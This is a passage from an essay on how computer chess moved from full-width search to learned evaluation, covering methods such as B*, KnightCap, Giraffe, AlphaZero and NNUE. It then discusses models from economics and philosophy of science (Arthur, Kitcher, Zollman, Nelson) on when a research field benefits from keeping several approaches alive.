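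Full-width chess also produced ideas that other researchers could use. Schaeffer's own list included iterative deepening, which works in other search problems, and the discovery that simple brute force can achieve a lot. Marsland thought the rest of AI should copy the championships, because they showed which methods had worked and allowed direct comparison from year to year.

Some of the critics also underestimated how far the dominant method could go. In 1991 Schaeffer expected conventional methods to fall short of the world champion "for a long time to come". He wrote that it was still easy to set up a position that a program would not understand even if it ran 1,000 times faster. Deep Blue beat the champion six years later. Marsland had allowed up to 25 years for a computer to win a 12-game match. McCarthy's forecast was much better. He wrote in 1989 that known techniques and faster hardware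 might well beat the champion within ten years. His objection is harder to dismiss than Schaeffer's because it never depended on full-width search failing.

Rich Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, made the strongest defence in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that AI researchers keep trying to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then slows, and general methods that can use more computing power do better. Chess was one of his main examples, along with Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, programmers were right to abandon Pioneer and PARADISE, because people had to write those programs' knowledge by hand, while computers got faster anyway.

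Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* supports the choice of search over hand-written plans, but it also suggests that learning deserved more effort than it got. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that make good use of growing computing power, and chess programmers had put nearly all their effort into search. Their evaluation functions were full of the hand-written human knowledge that he warned against. Even Feng-hsiung Hsu, whose machines won with full-width search, had doubts about relying on that knowledge. He told the 1991 panel that several rounds of changes by chess experts had failed to improve Deep Thought's evaluation function much, and had sometimes made the machine play worse. He suggested letting experts name the important features and using statistics from databases of games to work out most of the weights.

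### Playing strength

The best evidence on lost playing strength comes from Hitech, the chess machine that Berliner's group built in the 1980s to run the B* search method. Hitech played so well with ordinary alpha-beta search that the group set B* aside. Andrew Palay, whose thesis had greatly improved B*, took a job elsewhere. Work on B* resumed only in 1990, and Berliner and McConnell later wrote that it had been "foolish not to pursue both approaches in parallel".

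In the last tests, B* Hitech played 24 games against ordinary Hitech with the same hardware and time, and lost 14 to 10. Berliner and McConnell estimated B* Hitech's rating at roughly 2350 on the American scale, about 65 points below ordinary Hitech's. If doubling a computer's speed adds about 100 rating points, a machine less than twice as fast would have made up the difference.

Twenty-four games are too few to show for certain which program was stronger. The result also slightly overstates B*'s strength, because B* played endings badly and ordinary Hitech took over from it in 13 of the games. But many people had worked on alpha-beta programs for decades, while a small group had worked on B* for only a few years. Most of B*'s deficit came from closed positions, where it scored 2.5 points out of 8. Over the other 16 games it finished only one point behind.

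Berliner and McConnell thought that B* would benefit more from faster computers. On a set of test problems worth 1,100 points, ordinary Hitech scored 770 and improved to 815 with four times as much thinking time. B* scored 704 and improved to 765 with only twice as much. These results offer some support for their view, but B* started from a lower score, and extra time did not help it at all on the opening problems. By the early 1990s, the field had probably given up little playing strength by switching to full-width search, at least compared with B*. How much it had given up compared with learning programs was unclear, because nobody had developed one nearly as far.

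### Scientific understanding

McCarthy gave an example of the understanding he thought was missing. Berliner's 1974 thesis included an ending in which White wins by walking the king around a chain of pawns and capturing one from behind. A program searching five plies would miss this plan and move its king towards the centre. In 1989 McCarthy asked several entrants at the world computer championship to try the position. All their programs found the right move in 3 to 20 seconds, using brute force and tables of positions they had already searched.

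A person solves the problem differently. The black king has to stay within a group of eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen, but its exact moves within those squares do not matter. The player can therefore treat the white king's long walk as a single step. McCarthy pointed out that starting the white king further away would make the solution several moves longer but no harder for a person to find. He wanted a mathematical theory of such shortened search trees. The programs had found the winning move, but they had not helped him explain how a person could find it with so little searching.

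Endgame databases raised a similar problem. They showed that chess books were wrong about some endings, but McCarthy was unsure how much of the information anyone could summarise in a form people could learn.

This was a real loss to the study of chess, but it is harder to tell whether AI as a whole lost much. Researchers could study planning and learning in other settings, and by 1991 David Wilkins, who wrote PARADISE, thought they should. He recommended Go, which was too large for brute force, or a tournament in which programs received the rules of a new game at the start of each match. The 1991 panel criticized alternative programs partly because their developers had tested them on small parts of chess, where the computing time needed to apply knowledge hardly mattered, so more work of that sort might have taught researchers little.

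### Time

The remaining question is how much sooner chess programs could have become as strong as they did. Michael Hippke tried to measure part of this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He ran 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs with a hand-written evaluation function, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He slowed it down by limiting the number of positions it could search, and used old benchmarks to work out which computers those limits matched.

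Stockfish 8 reached Garry Kasparov's rating of about 2850 with 68 million instructions per second, and an Intel 486 desktop processor from 1994 could run about 70 million. With better software, an ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before a supercomputer beat him. Hippke put the largest gap between old and new programs at two to three orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. In 1989 McCarthy had predicted that search would become thousands or even millions of times more efficient. He was right to expect a large improvement, but Hippke's estimate is at or below the bottom of that range.

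Hippke slowed the program down instead of running it on a real 486. He kept its memory constant, which he admitted might be unrealistic for very old machines. Desktop computers in 1994 usually had only a few megabytes, and a chess program with less memory has to repeat more of its search. His estimates of computing power could be off by as much as 50 percent, but that matters little when the gap is a factor of 100 or more.

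Most of the ten-year gap came from improvements within the dominant method rather than from abandoning the alternatives, because Stockfish 8 still used alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation function. It spent less effort on unpromising moves than the early full-width programs did, which partly revived the argument for selective search, but it did not use Pioneer's trajectories, B*'s optimistic values or Morph's learned patterns. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores positions with a neural network, and found that it needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000. On 1990s computers, a neural network would probably have been the slower route to strong play even if somebody had already trained it.

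Programmers in 1994 also could not have written Stockfish 8. Its developers tested small changes by having the program play thousands of games against itself, on computers roughly 1,000 times faster than a 486. Some of the missing ideas were simple enough that programmers could have found them earlier, but the fine-tuning required faster hardware.

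## How did the abandoned ideas return to chess?

The people who wrote full-width programs brought back selective search themselves, in forms that avoided the worst faults of "best n". Learned evaluation took longer to return, and was mainly the work of people outside the leading chess teams.

### Selective search inside full-width programs

Later programmers found that searching doubtful moves less deeply, instead of discarding them, saved nearly as much time as "best n" did. They could use some of that time to search critical moves more deeply.

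With *singular extensions*, which Hsu's team developed for Deep Thought, the program searches a move further if it is clearly better than all the alternatives, because the whole line may depend on it. This takes extra time but doesn't discard any moves.

In *null-move pruning*, the program lets the player whose turn it is pass, then searches the opponent's replies less deeply than usual. If the position is still so good for the player who passed that the opponent would have avoided it, the program drops the line, because a real move would almost certainly be even better. B* had used a free turn in a similar way, to find threats. If each ply multiplies the work by 5.5, a search three plies shallower takes about 1/166 of the work. The test gives wrong answers in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the player's position worse, so programs use simple rules to avoid it where zugzwang is likely.

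*Late-move reductions* depend on sorting the moves well. The program searches the first few moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. If a later move scores better than expected, the program searches it again at full depth.

These methods are safer than "best n" because they base the decision on a search and most of their mistakes are corrected as the search deepens. Suppose a program searches 12 plies deep but searches a good move three plies less because it has ranked the move low. It still searches nine plies into that line, and it will search 12 plies into it once the main search reaches 15. A "best n" program would never have searched the move. The difference is one of degree, though. Lai notes that by 2015, Stockfish and its rival Komodo also left some moves at the end of long lists unsearched.

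Lai's own program, Giraffe, shows how hard the old approach would have been even with a much better move generator. Lai trained a neural network to guess the best move without looking ahead. Its first choice was right 46 percent of the time, and its top three included the best move 70 percent of the time. But its top 11 left out the best move in nearly 10 percent of positions. By the same rough calculation applied to the generators of the 1970s, a program that kept only those 11 moves would get through a 40-move game without omitting the best move about 2 percent of the time (0.904^40). Lai instead used the network to divide the search effort among moves. Giraffe followed any line that had more than a one in ten million chance of being the best play for both sides. The network's guesses added about 48 Elo points when the time they took was ignored, and about 20 when that time was counted.

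Selective techniques, along with better evaluation, help explain why modern programs need less raw speed. In 2017 Stockfish 8 examined about 70 million positions a second on a large computer, roughly a third of Deep Blue's rate, yet it was far stronger.

### KnightCap learns its weights

Chess programmers had some evidence for their belief that neural networks were too slow. In 1995 Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, which scored positions with a network, won only about 13 percent of its games against the free program GNU Chess. Thrun blamed the network's slowness, since it took about 100 times as long to score a position as an ordinary evaluation function did. At 100 rating points per doubling of speed, a network that slow would have to make up more than 650 points by evaluating positions better.

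Baxter and colleagues therefore kept a *linear* evaluation function in KnightCap, one that multiplies each feature of a position by a weight and adds up the results. People chose the features, and the program learned the weights. After each game, KnightCap compared its scores from move to move. If one score put it a pawn ahead and a score soon afterwards put it level, the earlier score had probably been too high, and the program adjusted the weights to lower it. It made the correction at the last position of the line it had predicted, because the score came from that position.

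KnightCap began with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. Its rating on an internet chess server rose from 1650 to 2150 in three days and 308 games. The learned weights were perhaps 50 to 100 rating points better than a set the programmers wrote by hand. KnightCap also beat the strong free program Crafty when Crafty could search only as deeply as KnightCap did. Without that limit, faster programs beat it easily. Baxter and colleagues doubted that better evaluation could fix this, and thought there was more to gain from "learning to search selectively".

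They also tried having KnightCap learn by playing itself. After 600 games, that version scored only 11 percent against the one that had learned online. Chess has no dice to vary the games, so a program playing itself tends to repeat them. When they started KnightCap with every piece valued the same as a pawn, it improved by only about 300 points in more than 1,000 games online. In the 1990s, these results were reasonable grounds for thinking a chess program needed human opponents and a good starting point, but the experiments were tiny by later standards.

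### Giraffe and DeepChess

Lai returned to the problem in his 2015 master's thesis at Imperial College London. His program, Giraffe, replaced the linear function with a neural network, which can represent how the value of one feature depends on others. The network received 363 numbers describing the position, such as where each piece stood and how far it could move. Lai first trained it on a simple count of material, and it then learned from self-play. To vary the games, he started them from millions of different positions and made one random move in each before self-play began. Training took about 72 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores.

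On a standard set of 1,500 positions that test strategic understanding, Giraffe's score rose from about 6,000 to about 9,500 out of 15,000. Lai judged this comparable to the best hand-written evaluation functions. Giraffe played at roughly International Master level, with a rating around 2400, still far below the top programs. It also searched more slowly than they did, though by less than a factor of ten. Lai suggested closing that gap by saving partial results inside the network, because most positions in a search differ only slightly from one another.

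In *DeepChess*, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2016) took up an idea close to Huberman's and compared positions instead of scoring them. They trained a network on pairs of positions, one from a game White had won and one from a game Black had won. The network had to pick the position that was better for White, and it got 98 percent of new pairs right. They then trained a smaller, faster network to copy it, and rewrote alpha-beta search so that alpha and beta were positions to beat rather than numbers.

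DeepChess replaced more than 100 hand-tuned parameters in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, with a neural network. The new version was four times slower at evaluating positions, but it scored 51.5 to 48.5 against the original. With four times as much thinking time, it won 63.5 to 36.5, a lead of 96 Elo points. Each match was only 100 games, so the first result could easily have gone the other way. But it was good evidence that a learned evaluation could make up for most or all of its slowness, which NeuroChess had not come close to doing.

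David and colleagues still thought alpha-beta was the only suitable search. They wrote that Monte Carlo search, which had recently succeeded in Go, could not be applied to chess, because a single good reply can ruin a position where every other reply looks harmless.

### AlphaZero

A year later the AI company DeepMind used Monte Carlo search to beat Stockfish. Lai had joined the team. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the program, AlphaZero, which was a more general version of a program for Go. For a position s, AlphaZero's single neural network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

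1. The network starts with random settings, so its first judgments are worthless.
2. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play down the tree. It favours moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has not yet tried often.
3. It chooses a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations tried each one. These proportions are called π.
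4. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. AlphaZero adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
6. It plays the next games with the adjusted network.

The adjustment reduces the error

l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²,

where a runs over the moves, θ stands for the network's settings and the last term discourages extreme settings. The second term is what lets the program improve on itself. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 percent, but the simulations keep finding good results after it and try it 400 times out of 800. The target for that move becomes 50 percent. The network learns to guess what the search would have found, and the next search starts from better guesses.

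AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, about 70,000 times as many as KnightCap had played against itself. It overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours. ChessBase's *The future is here AlphaZero learns chess* reported that AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match, a score of 64 to 36. That corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. The conditions did not suit Stockfish, which had little memory for the number of processors it used. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions.

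The second test, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), was fairer. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of computer it used in championships. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew 839. Its lead fell to about 52 Elo points, but a lead of that size over 1,000 games leaves no real doubt that it was stronger. It also won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

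AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second in that match, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* quotes Kasparov as saying that it came close to the "Type B" chess Shannon had imagined. The comparison is fair, though AlphaZero never rules out a legal move completely. It also combines scores differently from a minimax program. A minimax score depends on a single final position, so one large error by the network can decide the move. AlphaZero averages the values of many positions, and Silver and colleagues suggest that the network's errors then tend to cancel out. This may be why Monte Carlo search worked in chess once a good network guided it, although earlier versions had been weak.

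DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt it from the published description as a free program called Leela Chess Zero. By 2019, Leela had won the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish took the title back that October, still using a hand-written evaluation function. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. Gains measured between versions of one program tend to shrink against other opponents, but the old approach was clearly still improving.

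### A small network from shogi

The network that ended hand-written evaluation in Stockfish came from shogi, or Japanese chess. Most leading shogi programs already learned their evaluation functions. They used a linear function with a weight for each arrangement of three pieces, an approach that had spread after the code of one program, Bonanza, was published in 2009. The function was fast because a move changes only a few arrangements, so the program can adjust the previous score instead of calculating a new one. But a linear function cannot directly express that an arrangement is good in one situation and useless in another.

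Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, found a way to give a neural network the same speed on an ordinary processor. The design became known as NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Each of its inputs stands for one placement of a player's own king together with one other piece, and is 1 if that pair is on the board and 0 if it is not. The first layer of the network keeps 256 running totals for each player. After a move, the program updates them:

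new totals = old totals − weights of inputs that switched off + weights of inputs that switched on.

The first layer has 125,388 × 256 weights, about 32 million. Moving a piece other than the king to an empty square switches one input off and another on for each player, so updating this layer takes only about a thousand additions. The program must recalculate the later layers in full, but they have just 17,440 weights in total. Nasu had in effect solved the problem that led Baxter and colleagues to rule out networks, in much the way Lai had suggested.

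Volunteers adapted NNUE to Stockfish, and Stockfish's developers adopted it in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 games at 10 seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, and a gain of 89 points over 40,000 games at twice that time with eight processor threads. Both figures have a margin of error of about two points. Computer Chess Index (2026) gives independent ratings for version 11 and for version 12, the first release with NNUE.

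| Time for each side | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 12 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds + 0.08 per move | 3158 | 3326 | 168 |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | 3383 | 3488 | 105 |
| 144 seconds + 1.12 per move | 3440 | 3530 | 90 |

These gains include the effects of everything else that changed between the two versions. They shrink as the programs get more time, perhaps because deeper search makes up for some of the knowledge that the old evaluation function lacked. Even at the slowest speed, Stockfish gained 90 points in under eight months, compared with 131 over the previous three years.

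For a while the developers kept both kinds of evaluation. The network scored fairly balanced positions, and the hand-written function scored lopsided ones, where it was faster and good enough. *Stockfish NNUE* reports that combining them gained about 20 Elo points. In version 16.1 (2024), the developers replaced the hand-written function with a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. They removed that network too in Stockfish 19 (2026).

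Leela also contributed to Stockfish's success. For version 14, the Leela team provided billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, which Stockfish's developers combined with billions of their own. The developers said that sharing the data freely had been essential. By version 19, they were training on hundreds of billions of positions rescored by a Leela network. They reported that this version gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search and can examine far more positions than Leela, but its small network contains some of what Leela learned through a different kind of search. Leela has also kept competing, and was the challenger in most of the major finals around 2023, according to Stockfish's notes for version 16.

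A few years before Giraffe, Ensmenger judged that computer chess had had no second act, but that judgment is now out of date. McCarthy's complaint about racing fruit flies is also somewhat weaker now, because AlphaZero learned shogi and Go with almost the same settings it used for chess. In 2018 it won 91 percent of its games against a champion shogi program.

### Who kept the ideas alive

No chess organisation set out to preserve learned evaluation. KnightCap and DeepChess came from small university groups. Giraffe was one student's project, though it relied on a university computing cluster and hundreds of people who played against it online. Nasu entered the shogi championship with a hobby club, published the design and hoped others would build on it.

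Work on other games mattered even more. Go has so many legal moves that full-width search never worked well, so Go programmers had to develop other methods. Shogi programmers did use alpha-beta, but they had been using machine learning to tune their evaluation functions for years while most chess programmers tuned theirs by hand. A chess programmer in 2015 who saw little reason to work on neural networks could still benefit from the work of programmers in other games who had better reasons to do so. DeepMind added more money and hardware than any chess team had, for a project aimed at general learning rather than chess.

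It was lucky that closely related games had different dominant methods and that it was easy to test an idea from one game in another. The return of selective search depended less on luck, because programmers could add it to existing full-width programs a little at a time and keep whatever won more games.

### Could they have worked earlier?

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers had the basic methods decades before they had suitable chips, and progress sped up when they turned to graphics processors, which video games had made cheap.

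AlphaZero fits this account well. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its training games, which would have taken a single chip about five years. Nobody could have generated so many games this way in the 1990s, so chess programmers lost little by not trying.

Better hardware only partly explains NNUE, because Nasu changed the network to suit the processor. Its first layer takes up about 64 megabytes, far too much for a desktop computer in 1994 but not in the mid-2000s. NNUE also depends on instructions that process many small numbers at once, which older processors had in a weaker form. A smaller version could probably have run ten years earlier, although training it would have been slow. The programmers who thought networks were too slow were right about the ones people had tried, but for about twenty years hardly anyone in chess tried to design one that was fast enough.

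KnightCap's method worked on ordinary computers in the 1990s. Hsu had suggested something similar in 1991, and chess programmers could have made more use of it. Older machines could also have run the selective techniques, but not the thousands of test games needed to tune them. Lai played 3,000 games just to measure one improvement to within 12 Elo points.

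## When does it pay to keep several approaches alive?

Chess programmers could take up learned evaluation again because people outside the leading chess teams had kept working on it. Economists and philosophers of science have studied whether a field should deliberately support that kind of variety, mostly using simple mathematical models. The answer depends heavily on whether the approaches tend to fail in the same cases and on how many researchers the field can divide among them.

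### How small events can lock in a method

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the best-known model of lock-in. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined two new technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Research methods often improve the same way, because each new user may add software, published results and students who know the method.

Suppose researchers choose between methods A and B one at a time, in random order, and then keep to their choice. Half of them are naturally suited to A and half to B. If a people already use A and b people already use B, the next person's payoffs are:

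| | From method A | From method B |
|---|---|---|
| Person suited to A | 10 + a | 7 + b |
| Person suited to B | 7 + a | 10 + b |

At first everyone picks the method that suits them, so each choice is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Suppose 12 people have chosen A and eight have chosen B. A newcomer suited to B now gets 19 from A and only 18 from B, so they pick A. Once either method leads by more than three, everyone picks it and its lead keeps growing. Starting from a tie, it takes 16 choices on average for one method to get that far ahead, and A and B are equally likely to do it. If A takes an early lead of two, its chance of winning is already 75 percent.

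An observer who knows everybody's preferences can predict that one method will take over, but not which one, and the winner may be the worse method. Suppose everyone has the same preferences. Method A is worth 10 + a to the next person who chooses it, where a is the number of people who have already chosen it. Method B is worth 7 + 2b, where b is the same count for B, so B improves twice as fast. The first person picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. The twenty-first person gets 30 from A, but would have got 47 from B if the first 20 had chosen it.

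Reversing the process soon becomes expensive. In the original example, when A leads by four, a bonus of just over 1 is enough to make the next person suited to B choose B. When A leads by 20, the bonus must be more than 17. Arthur warned that a small subsidy for the losing technology would achieve nothing, while a large one might drive out the winner.

The result depends on a technology's benefits continuing to grow as more people use it. If those gains run out, both technologies can survive, and if crowding makes a technology less rewarding, people spread across both.

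Arthur's paper went through six years and 14 rewrites because it challenged economic orthodoxy, according to IIASA, the research institute that issued it as a working paper. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), added that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

Arthur's examples of lock-in included the QWERTY keyboard, the narrow gauge of British railways and possibly the petrol car, which gained a small lead over steam in the late 1890s. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in the 1990s that proven cases of lock-in to a worse technology are rare. Arthur had cited a report that the rival Dvorak keyboard was 35 percent faster than QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis argued that the main evidence for Dvorak came from a badly controlled US Navy study, and that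 a later government test had found no benefit in retraining typists. They also wanted stricter proof than a showing that another technology would have been better in hindsight, because people may have chosen sensibly with what they knew, and switching may cost more than it gains. They argued that when switching would bring a large gain, somebody usually has a reason to pay for it.

Chess gives each side some support. Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network within months after volunteers showed that it won more games. But until somebody had built that network, nobody could have proved that the field was missing one. Liebowitz and Margolis's standard is fair for keyboards, which people can test side by side, but it is harder to apply to a research method that nobody has developed.

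### How should ten researchers divide themselves?

Even without lock-in, sensible people can divide their work badly. If each of them backs the most promising idea, the result may not be best for the field. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, but a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that geology was better off for having them, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable on the evidence.

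Suppose ten researchers are trying to solve a problem. There is a 60 percent chance that method A is able to solve it and a 30 percent chance that method B is. If a method can work, each person using it has a 20 percent chance of finding the solution. With n people, the chances of success are

A: 0.6(1 − 0.8^n)  and  B: 0.3(1 − 0.8^n).

A is better for any number of people, so researchers who each choose the better method will all use A. They succeed with probability 0.536. If two of them move to B, A's chance falls to 0.499 and B's rises from zero to 0.108. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

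0.499 + 0.108 − (0.499 × 0.108) = 0.553.

This is the best possible split. It helps because the last people to join A mostly search where their colleagues are already searching, and the tenth adds only 0.016 to A's chance of success. Such duplication is common in practice. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) begin *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* by observing that separate teams often make similar advances independently.

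But the gain is less than two percentage points, and it depends on assuming that the two methods succeed or fail independently. Kitcher assumed that the two methods never both succeed, which makes a split look much better. At the other extreme, B might work only on problems that A could also solve. The table gives the chance of success in each case.

| People on A and B | Never both succeed | Independent | B can work only where A can |
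|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.579 | 0.548 | 0.528 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.607 | 0.553 | 0.517 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.621 | 0.551 | 0.505 |
| 6 and 4 | 0.620 | 0.541 | 0.489 |

In the last column, every person who moves to B lowers the chance of success. If both methods can work, that person is as useful on B as on A, but if only A can work, their work on B is wasted. B is equally promising in all three columns. The columns differ in how often B would work when A fails, and this matters more to the field than how promising B looks by itself.

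The number of people matters too. With six researchers or fewer, all of them should use A, even if the methods are independent. With 20, the best split is 13 on A and seven on B, which raises the chance of success from 0.593 with everyone on A to 0.670, a far bigger gain than ten people can get. A short deadline has the same effect as a small field. If it cuts each person's chance of finding a solution from 20 percent to 5, ten researchers should all use A. This is the strongest argument for concentration, because it holds even when everyone agrees that B might work where A fails.

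### Can ambition produce the right split?

Most researchers choose their own methods, so Kitcher asked what would happen if they cared only about winning a prize. If the people using a method share its expected credit equally, each researcher can expect 0.054 of a prize when all ten are on A. Someone who moves to B alone can expect 0.060, so one person moves. A second person stays on A, where they can expect 0.058, because joining B would reduce that to 0.054. The researchers settle with nine on A and one on B. Their chance of success is then 0.548, which is about 70 percent of the possible gain over putting everyone on A. Selfish researchers do better here than people who just want to use the best method.

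This fails when a method needs a critical mass of people. Kitcher also considered methods whose chance of success rises slowly as the first researchers join, then quickly, then slowly again. Using his formula, suppose there are 20 researchers and each method needs six people to reach its full chance of success, again 60 percent for A and 30 percent for B, with no chance that both succeed. If all 20 use A, each can expect 0.030 of a prize. A person who moves to B alone can expect only 0.022, and so will stay with A. Two people who move together can expect 0.039 each. The field could raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9 by putting at least six people on each method, but no individual has a reason to move first. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory director, who can move a whole group of students at once.

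Scientists don't usually share credit equally, either, because the priority rule gives nearly all of it to whoever makes a discovery first. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explained the rule as a way of distributing effort between research programmes. A second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society, so rewarding only the first roughly matches what society gains. It also gives researchers a reason to avoid a method if many rivals using it are likely to make the discovery before them. Strevens compared the rule with a scheme that rewards people for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the ten-person example, that scheme leads to a split of seven and three and a success rate of 0.551, very close to the best possible.

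*Novelty versus Replicability* (2022) objects that Strevens's defence of the priority rule assumes findings can be replicated. If many first discoveries turn out to be wrong, a second team that checks a result does valuable work, but the rule gives it little or no credit.

Researchers also struggle to divide themselves well among projects because each must know what the others are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally promising projects, one of which was harder and needed more people. They scattered the scientists over a surface and let each see only those within a certain distance. When scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves well. When they could see about a third of the field, most chose the easier project, although there were more than enough people for both.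 When they could see less than about an eighth, none chose the harder project. Each scientist saw few people on the easier project and concluded that it still needed help.

Economists have found other reasons for crowding. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) reviews a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the leading technology even when society would benefit from keeping a second one alive. Whoever maintains the alternative bears the cost, but most of the benefit goes to other people if they one day need it. Prizes and ambition may therefore produce some variety, but there is no reason to expect enough of it.

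### Agreeing too early

In the models so far, each method's promise is known. In practice, researchers learn about it partly from one another, which can make them agree too soon. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives an example. People take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. You are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your own evidence, and the next two announcements add slightly more evidence for red. You therefore say "red", and so does everyone after you, even if most of them draw more blue than red. The group may be wrong even though everyone has reasoned correctly. In laboratory versions of this game, groups also failed to use all the information their members held.

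Sharing full results instead of bare opinions helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated a community that behaves like doctors choosing between an old drug, known to work half the time, and a new one that is slightly better. Each doctor starts with a random opinion about the new drug, prescribes whichever drug seems better, and updates that opinion using results from colleagues in their network. Doctors who give up on the new drug stop producing evidence about it, so if all of them give up, they never learn that it is better.

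Zollman found that communities with fewer links between members took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug. In a fully connected group, everyone sees the same unlucky results and may abandon the new drug together. In a sparser network, some doctors never see those results and keep testing the drug. In later work, he got a similar benefit by starting some doctors with opinions that took a lot of evidence to change.

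*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations under a wider range of conditions. Zollman had studied groups of up to ten researchers, with a new drug that worked 50.1 percent of the time and an old one that worked 50 percent of the time. If a doctor gave the new drug to 1,000 patients, there would be about a 46 percent chance that fewer than 500 would recover, making the better drug look worse. If the new drug worked 55 percent of the time, that chance would be less than one in 1,000. Rosenstock and colleagues found that sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were nearly equal. Otherwise it only slowed learning. In an earlier draft, they called reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

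They are right about the advice, but a small field working on a hard question can still abandon an option after a few poor results, and an abandoned option produces no new evidence. Chess programmers had little evidence about neural networks after NeuroChess lost most of its games in 1995. It would have been more useful for someone to keep testing networks than for the programmers to hear less about the failure.

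The risk is greater when researchers cannot measure success properly. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists gathered data, trained small neural networks as their theories and copied parts of one another's networks. The scientists could measure how well a theory fitted the data they had collected, but not how well it described the simulated world. When they strongly preferred to copy theories that looked successful, the typical error was 114 percent for the worst quarter of theories and 88 percent for the best quarter. When they copied without regard to success, the figures were 168 percent and 68 percent. The average error hardly differed between the two conditions. Copying theories that looked successful removed bad ones, but it also made the remaining theories so alike that the scientists rarely found better ones.

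The simulated scientists' success looked greater than it was even when nobody copied, and the gap grew as the simulated world became more complex. These scientists are much simpler than real ones, so the percentages should not be applied to any actual field. The trade-off is still plausible. Copying leaders makes sense for a field that mainly wants to avoid bad work, but it is riskier for one that needs a breakthrough.

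### Starting several projects and stopping most of them

A field can try several approaches before choosing among them. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that a developer who cannot tell in advance which design will work best should often start several, as long as the early stages are cheap. The developer can then use the first trials to identify the promising designs and stop the others before the expensive work begins.

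Suppose each of several approaches has a 30 percent chance of being excellent, worth 100, and is otherwise worth 40. A trial shows which it is, and the developer then completes only one. The kth approach in the trials adds an expected

60 × 0.3 × 0.7^(k−1)

to the value of the final choice, because it helps only if it is excellent and none of the others is. The second approach adds 12.6, the third 8.8 and the seventh 2.1. If a trial costs 2, it is worth trying seven approaches. If it costs 10, it is worth trying two. If the only way to judge an approach is to spend 30 on completing it, the developer should pick one and hope.

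A developer with plenty of time could save money by trying the approaches one at a time and stopping at the first excellent one. Running the trials in parallel costs more but gives an answer sooner, so it makes most sense when delay would do the most harm. As in Kitcher's model, it helps only if the approaches don't all fail for the same reason. If they are either all excellent or all mediocre, the developer learns as much from one trial as from seven.

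Nelson's argument justifies stopping projects as well as starting them, and both the critics and the defenders of full-width chess could have used it. Slate and Atkin gave selective search a long trial before they stopped, while Berliner's group set B* aside before testing it properly. In practice, it is hard to decide how long a trial should last, because an approach that matures slowly looks much like one that doesn't work.

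### A team of AlphaZeros

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested the value of variety in chess by training a version of AlphaZero as a team of ten players with different styles. All ten shared one neural network, with an extra input to identify the player. Together they played the same number of training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

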